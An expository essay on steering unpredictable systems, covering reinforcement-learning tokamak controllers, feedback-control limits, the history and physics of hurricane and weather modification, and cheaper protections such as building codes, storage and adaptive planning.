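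Two simulations from late 2026 tested harder tasks. Adishchev and colleagues trained one controller to enlarge a small plasma and move it away from the wall. It adjusted the magnets every millisecond, while a conventional controller handled the fastest job, keeping the plasma from drifting up or down. In tests of 1,024 different targets, the trained controller formed the desired type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. It held the plasma to the end about three quarters of the time when the target current was below 300 kiloamperes, but only 28% of the time when the target was higher. The team believes that many of the failed targets may be impossible for this machine to reach without extra heating, whichever controller it uses.

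*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the giant fusion reactor under construction in France. The controller regulated the plasma's heat energy and the twist of its magnetic field, which affects stability. Both change slowly, so it acted only twice a second. It still worked when the researchers replaced the simulator's model of how heat escapes with different ones, which suggests it had learned to respond to the plasma rather than simply memorised a sequence of settings.

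They also gave the controller false readings of the heat energy, and it adjusted the plasma in response. This is sensible for a controller that can't detect the fault, but it moves the true energy away from the target. Frequent measurement averages out or corrects random errors, but a sensor that always reads too high will mislead even a very fast controller unless something else reveals the fault.

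### When speed can replace intelligence

A fast controller can control an unpredictable system with a simple rule if its sensors are quick enough, its actuator can move the system far enough and its model can predict one step ahead accurately enough. In the population example, the gamekeeper's rule is to multiply the deviation by ten. The example also shows how fully each condition must be met.

The method works even with a poor model, as long as the true effect of changing r is within about 53% of the gamekeeper's estimate. If the effect is 40% larger than estimated, each correction overshoots, but the deviation still shrinks to 76% of its previous size (0.4 × 1.9). If the gamekeeper gets the direction wrong, however, each correction doubles the error growth from 1.9-fold to 3.8-fold, and reacting faster makes matters worse.

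Delay is much more harmful. If the gamekeeper's counts are wrong by 0.001 and arrive three steps late, the error can grow to 0.013 before the correction takes effect, which is outside the range in which small corrections work. Counts a hundred times more precise would allow about seven more steps of delay. Better prediction can therefore make up for slow reactions, but the tolerable delay grows only with the logarithm of precision, as the length of a forecast does. The controller has to predict only as far ahead as its own reaction time. Xing and colleagues describe a Chinese tokamak, EAST, that uses prediction to compensate for delay, which lets it control faster instabilities.

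The strength of the actuator sets another limit. If the gamekeeper could change r by only 0.01, the population would have to be within 0.001 of the target before control could begin, and counts with an error of 0.001 would be too inaccurate to keep it there. Someone more intelligent might find a different setting to adjust. If there isn't one, the gamekeeper needs more accurate counts or a stronger influence on the population.

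In a few cases, speed can replace both measurement and intelligence. An upside-down pendulum normally falls, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm above and below its midpoint, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The motor runs without a sensor or any other information about the pendulum. This doesn't contradict the data-rate theorem, which gives the information needed to hold a system at an unstable position, because the vibration makes the upright position stable.

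Speed alone doesn't determine which state is worth holding or how to reach it. People had to decide to send ISEE-3 to a comet and choose the shape of the plasma in TCV. Speed also can't help someone who gets only one chance to act, like the player who launches a ball at Heninger's three disks. And a system with many unstable directions needs enough sensors and actuators to deal with all of them, though a controller with a modest goal may not have to. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a theory similar to Touchette and Lloyd's to turbulent flow along a wall, where the aim is only to reduce drag by acting at the surface. Steadying every eddy in that flow would be a far larger task. The atmosphere has vastly more eddies, and it isn't surrounded by control coils as the plasma in TCV is.

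## Weather control and protection against weather

The atmosphere is the hardest test of the argument that a capable agent can steer what it can't predict. Anyone who wants to control the weather can only use what they can drop from an aircraft or beam down from space. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, hoped to do it anyway. He is often credited with saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the saying to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, in which Dyson recalled a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The wording is therefore Dyson's, and von Neumann may have put it differently.

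In Dyson's account, von Neumann wanted computers to divide the atmosphere into stable regions, which meteorologists would forecast, and unstable ones, which they would control. Aircraft with smoke generators would warm or cool the air wherever a small change would have the most effect. They might stop a hurricane by cooling a patch of air before it began to rise and spin. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s.

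Dyson thought the plan failed because von Neumann didn't know about chaos. A small push to a chaotic system usually moves it onto another equally unpredictable path. This is a good objection to a single push, but a controller that keeps measuring and pushing can hold some chaotic systems steady, as one did with the magnetic ribbon. Whether that could work for the weather depends on how well people can measure the atmosphere and how hard they can push it.

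Von Neumann's own writing relied less on delicate pushes than the saying suggests. *Can We Survive Technology?*, his 1955 magazine article, proposed melting ice fields and changing the local climate by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over the ice or in the air above it. He thought this would cost about as much as building a railway system, and that people might also correct or weaken hurricanes and invasions of polar air. He considered prediction necessary for control, and thought the main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, though he expected science to overcome it soon.

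The same article noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. People can evidently change the climate without any skill at forecasting, but producing a particular change in a particular place is much harder.

### Seeding hurricanes

The United States tried to weaken hurricanes in Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds around a storm's eyewall, the ring of fierce winds surrounding its calm centre. Silver iodide makes supercooled water (liquid water below its freezing point) freeze, which releases heat. The researchers hoped this heat would help a second eyewall form around the first and replace it, leaving a weaker storm.

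Researchers seeded four hurricanes on a total of eight days, including a trial in 1961. Winds fell by 10% to 30% on four of those days, which at first looked like success. But according to NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency, its researchers later found that second eyewalls often form in unseeded hurricanes, and that hurricanes contain little of the supercooled water that seeding needs.

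Eight days of seeding are too few to detect a moderate effect in something as variable as a hurricane. If untreated storms weakened that much on one day in four, and the days were independent, chance alone would produce four or more such days in eight about 11% of the time. Forecasts of storm strength were also poor, so nobody could say what a seeded storm would have done without seeding. The researchers needed better forecasts to tell whether seeding had any effect.

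### Calculating the right push

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman revived the idea of small pushes in 2002 with a proposal to control the weather worldwide. According to Time, the idea came to him in 1977, when he learned about chaos theory as a graduate student at MIT. He reasoned that as people observe and predict the atmosphere more accurately, they should be able to control it with smaller changes.

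Hoffman's team adapted a method called 4D-Var. Forecasters use it to find the smallest adjustment to a model's starting state that makes the model fit recent observations. Hoffman's team replaced the observations with the weather they wanted:

1. Simulate a hurricane and treat the simulation as the real storm.
2. Choose a goal for about six hours later, such as a different position or less damage.
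3. Search for the smallest change to the starting weather that achieves it.
4. Run the simulation again with that change and compare the two storms.

Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, in *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, tried this on a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. They moved the simulated storm about 100 km west, as intended. In one of their two cases, this kept the strongest winds offshore. In the other, the original simulation poorly matched Iniki's real track, so a change that suited the simulated storm might have been wrong for the real one.

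Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues (2005), in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, then tried to protect property from Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Florida in 1992. They assumed that a wind of U metres per second destroys a fraction D of the property it reaches, where

D = ½[1 + cos(π(90 − U)/(90 − 25))]

for winds between 25 and 90 metres per second. Slower winds do no damage and faster ones destroy everything. The computer looked for temperature changes that would keep both this damage and the changes themselves small.

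The simulated winds weakened as Andrew reached the coast, but only from about the fourth hour to the sixth, the period for which the computer calculated damage. By the eighth hour, damaging winds were spreading inland, so a controller would have to keep intervening. The changes still worked when the team transferred them to a more detailed version of the model, with a grid spacing of 7 km instead of 20 km. This is some evidence that they didn't depend on quirks of the first version, although both versions were simplifications of a real hurricane.

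### The energy required

A hurricane releases too much energy for anyone to overpower it. Fortune (2024) compares the heat from a fully developed hurricane to a ten-megaton nuclear bomb exploding every 20 minutes. That is about 35 terawatts, or ten times the average output of all the world's power stations.

Hoffman's team said that even the small changes in their simulations required enormous amounts of energy. They suggested supplying it from satellites that would collect sunlight and beam it down as microwaves at a frequency that water vapour absorbs. One satellite might deliver 6 gigawatts, enough to heat a patch of air 2 km square with about the intensity of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. But the air above a square 100 km on each side weighs about 100 billion tonnes. Warming it by 1°C within six hours would take nearly 5 terawatts, or about 800 satellites.

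Better calculations might reduce the energy needed to change the weather. In preliminary experiments, halving the spacing of the model's grid more than halved this energy, because the computer could choose a more precise pattern of changes. If this continued for five halvings, from 20 km to about 0.6 km, the energy would fall to less than a thirty-second of the original amount. A more intelligent controller would have an advantage here, because it could use better information to reduce the energy it needs. However, the trend comes from only a few simulations, and each finer pattern requires more detailed observations and more precise heating.

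### Staying on one wing of the butterfly

In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested how small a controller's pushes could be if it repeated them. They used Lorenz's three-variable model, whose path on a graph resembles a butterfly's two wings. The system circles one wing, then crosses to the other at irregular times. They tried to keep it on one wing.

They called their method a *control simulation experiment*. One run of the model stood in for nature, and the controller could observe it only through imperfect measurements. The controller used these to estimate the current state, then ran several forecasts from slightly different starting points. If a forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller compared it with one that stayed and pushed the "nature" run slightly toward the latter. It then took new measurements and repeated the process.

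The method kept the system on the chosen wing, and the controller did better when it looked further ahead. The pushes could be less than 3% of the size of the measurement errors. Measurement error would hide the effect of a single push that small, but the controller only had to keep the system from crossing to the other wing, and it could correct itself after every measurement.

Miyoshi and Sun hope to use the approach on real weather, for example by moving a weather system so that its rain falls where it does less damage. Physics World quotes them as saying this depends on the right tiny perturbations being "within our engineering capability". That condition is hard to meet, because the controller could directly change all three variables in their model, while a weather model has many millions and aircraft can change very few of them.

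### Nudging Hurricane Sandy

In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) made a similar attempt with a far more realistic model, the AI weather model Aurora. They looked for places upstream of a dangerous weather system where small disturbances would grow fastest. They then changed the temperature and humidity once at two or three of those places, several days before the worst of the weather.

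| Event | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Track moved about 322 km, after a nudge seven days before landfall |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Extreme cold weakened by about 10°C |
| Atmospheric river (a long band of moist air), 2022 | Moisture transport reduced by about 5% |

These results are weaker than they look, because Aurora's simulations may make nudging appear more reliable than it would be in the real atmosphere. None of the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. In the real atmosphere, a nudge's effects would have to compete with those of countless small disturbances that such models leave out.

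The nudges were also large, changing the local temperature by about 7–10°C. Huang and colleagues present them as a simulation of cloud seeding, but freezing one gram of supercooled water warms a kilogram of air by only about a third of a degree. Warming the air by 7°C would therefore require freezing about 20 grams of water per kilogram of air, many times more than most clouds contain. Water vapour settling on the new ice would add some heat, but probably not nearly enough.

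### Weather control in 2026

Real programmes are much more modest. Japan has the most ambitious official goal. According to Discover's *Scientists' Research Attempts to Target Typhoons*, its government wants a society safe from extreme wind and rain "by controlling and modifying the weather by 2050". The work includes the Typhoon Shot project and a plan for drone sailboats that would collect energy from a typhoon's winds. The programme, Moonshot Goal 8, was still at the research stage in mid-2026, when Huang and colleagues described its aim as showing by 2050 that weather modification is feasible.

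Some countries already seed clouds regularly. China runs the largest programme, to increase rain and snow and to suppress hail, and the United Arab Emirates seeds clouds for rain. Better evidence that seeding can work came in 2017 from SNOWIE, a set of field experiments in the United States. Researchers used radar, airborne instruments and chemical tracers to follow the process from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. They could show how much of the snow seeding had produced, while the Stormfury researchers never managed to show how much seeding had changed a hurricane's winds. But seeding needs suitable clouds, so it can't end a drought when the sky is clear.

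Past enthusiasm for weather control is a reason to be cautious about new promises. Fleming, in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*, describes repeated cycles of exaggerated claims, with a third beginning in the early 2000s. Hoffman and colleagues predicted in 2005 that experiments on real hurricanes might begin within 10–20 years. In 2026, Huang and colleagues were still proposing to start with more computer simulations.

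### Aim, force and blame

Anyone trying to steer a storm has to choose between a small push early and a large one late. Palmer puts the doubling time for errors in a cyclone at about three days. At that rate, moving a storm 300 km by landfall would require shifting it by roughly 150 km three days before, 75 km six days before or 19 km twelve days before. But twelve days before landfall, the hurricane often doesn't exist yet, and nobody can forecast which way a push would send it.

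Hoffman and colleagues suggested two ways around this problem. A controller could make many small corrections, as in the laboratory, or it could change the large-scale winds that steer the storm, which are predictable for longer, instead of the storm itself. Both require good forecasts. In laboratory devices, fast feedback makes long forecasts unnecessary, but a push to the atmosphere may take days to have a useful effect, so the controller must predict at least that far ahead.

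Successful weather control would also harm some people. A nudge to a hurricane might cut a city's risk of a direct hit from 60% to 20% but raise a small town's from 5% to 30%. If the storm then hit the town, the nudge would probably be to blame, because without it the town would have escaped in about five out of six such cases. But nobody could prove this for that particular storm, and the town's residents would be unlikely to accept the city's good fortune as compensation. Hoffman and colleagues point out that even a hurricane that disappeared could hurt farmers in the Midwest who needed its rain. They suspect that such political and legal problems may be harder than the scientific ones.

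The damage could cross borders, and governments might cause it deliberately. Von Neumann warned that any technique for improving the weather could also serve "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". During the Vietnam War, the US military seeded clouds to try to cause mudslides, which Design Museum Den Bosch's *Design for the planet* identifies as Operation Popeye. An international convention now bans hostile uses of environmental modification, but it does not settle who pays when a well-meant nudge causes damage. Huang and colleagues think that steering whole weather systems would require new institutions. A superintelligence might calculate better nudges, but it would still need other people's permission or the power to act without it.

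### Making the weather matter less

Hurricane Andrew did $50.5 billion of damage in 2020 dollars and led to major reforms of South Florida's building codes, according to WeatherNation's *Thirty Years of Progress in Hurricane Forecasting*. Strengthening buildings is much simpler than steering hurricanes, and Hoffman and colleagues' damage formula gives a sense of what it can achieve. Under the formula, a wind of 50 metres per second destroys 32% of the property it reaches if damage begins at 25 metres per second, but only about 10% if stronger roofs and windows raise that threshold to 40. Getting the same benefit by weakening the storm would require cutting its winds to 38 metres per second. Stronger buildings also protect against every later storm, whether or not anyone forecasts it.

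Heating a house avoids the problem and takes even less energy. Warming the air in an ordinary house by 20°C takes about 2 kilowatt-hours, not counting the heat that the walls absorb or that leaks out. A thermostat works without a weather forecast because it controls only the few hundred kilograms of air inside the house.

A farmer who irrigates from a reservoir doesn't need to know which weeks will be wet, only roughly how much rain will fall over several months, which is easier to predict. If rainfall in each week is independent and has a standard deviation equal to its average, the total over 26 weeks has a standard deviation of only 1/√26, or about 20%, of its average. A farmer who can store half a year's rain therefore faces much less uncertainty than one who depends on each week's rain. Real droughts last for months, so storage is less effective than this calculation suggests.

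Many weather disasters happen because people failed to take precautions they already understood. The Texas freeze of February 2021 killed 210 people, left 4.5 million customers without electricity and caused nearly $195 billion in damage. Huang and colleagues attribute this largely to power and water systems that nobody had prepared for winter. Texas had seen four such freezes in the previous 70 years or so, and the Midwest prepares for similar cold because it gets it regularly. Huang and colleagues also ask whether a nudge to the atmosphere could have diverted the Arctic air, but insulating pipes and power plants would have been a much safer way to prevent most of the harm.

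Protection has limits too, so Huang and colleagues want something to supplement it. If engineers design a sea wall or levee for a flood with a 1% chance each year, a family living behind it for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing a larger one. Designing for a flood with a 0.1% annual chance lowers the risk to 3% but costs more. Owners also neglect what they have built. More than 552 American dams failed because of water between 2000 and 2023. They failed in rain of a kind that comes about once every five to ten years, and forecasts can do little to prevent such failures.

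Insurance can spread the cost of disasters, but it can also encourage people to keep living in dangerous places. The US government's flood insurance programme is more than $20 billion in debt, partly because regulation keeps its premiums too low for the risk. Eight disasters account for over half of its total payouts. If premiums matched the risk, more people might choose to live somewhere safer, which would reduce flood damage even if floods remained just as unpredictable.

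### When long-range forecasts matter

All these precautions depend on some expectation about future weather, though usually about how often bad weather will come, not when. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen find that short-range forecasts can be much more important than long-range ones to someone who can adjust over time, even if adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. Such a person doesn't have to act now on a poor forecast for ten years ahead, because better forecasts will arrive before then.

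A simple model shows how this works. Each year a farmer chooses what share of the land, x, to plant with drought-resistant crops. The ideal share, θ, changes with the climate. The farmer wants to keep the following cost as low as possible over many years:

(x_t − θ_t)² + α(x_t − x_{t−1})²

The first term is the loss from planting the wrong share, and the second is the cost of changing it. A large α means that changes are expensive. The best choice is to move part of the way from last year's share towards a weighted average of the forecasts for this year and all later ones. The weight on each forecast is μ times the weight on the one for the year before, where μ is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

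μ + 1/μ = 2 + 1/α

| Cost of changing, α | Weight on this year's forecast | Total weight on forecasts ten or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 20% | 11% |
| 380 | 5% | 60% |

A farmer who can switch crops fairly cheaply can almost ignore the weather a decade from now. Even when α is 20, the next ten years get nearly nine tenths of the weight. The model counts every year equally, so a farmer who cared less about the distant future would give long-range forecasts even less weight.

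The last row is closer to the situation of a city deciding where to build. Nobody can cheaply move a harbour or a suburb, so a wrong forecast of sea level in 2080 could be very costly. But planners can sometimes buy the ability to adjust. Suppose a high sea wall costs $100 million, while a low one with foundations wide enough to support a higher wall costs $70 million, plus $40 million if the city later has to raise it. The second plan is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the extra height is below 75%. The city can then build the low wall, measure the sea level every year and decide whether to raise the wall once it has a better forecast.
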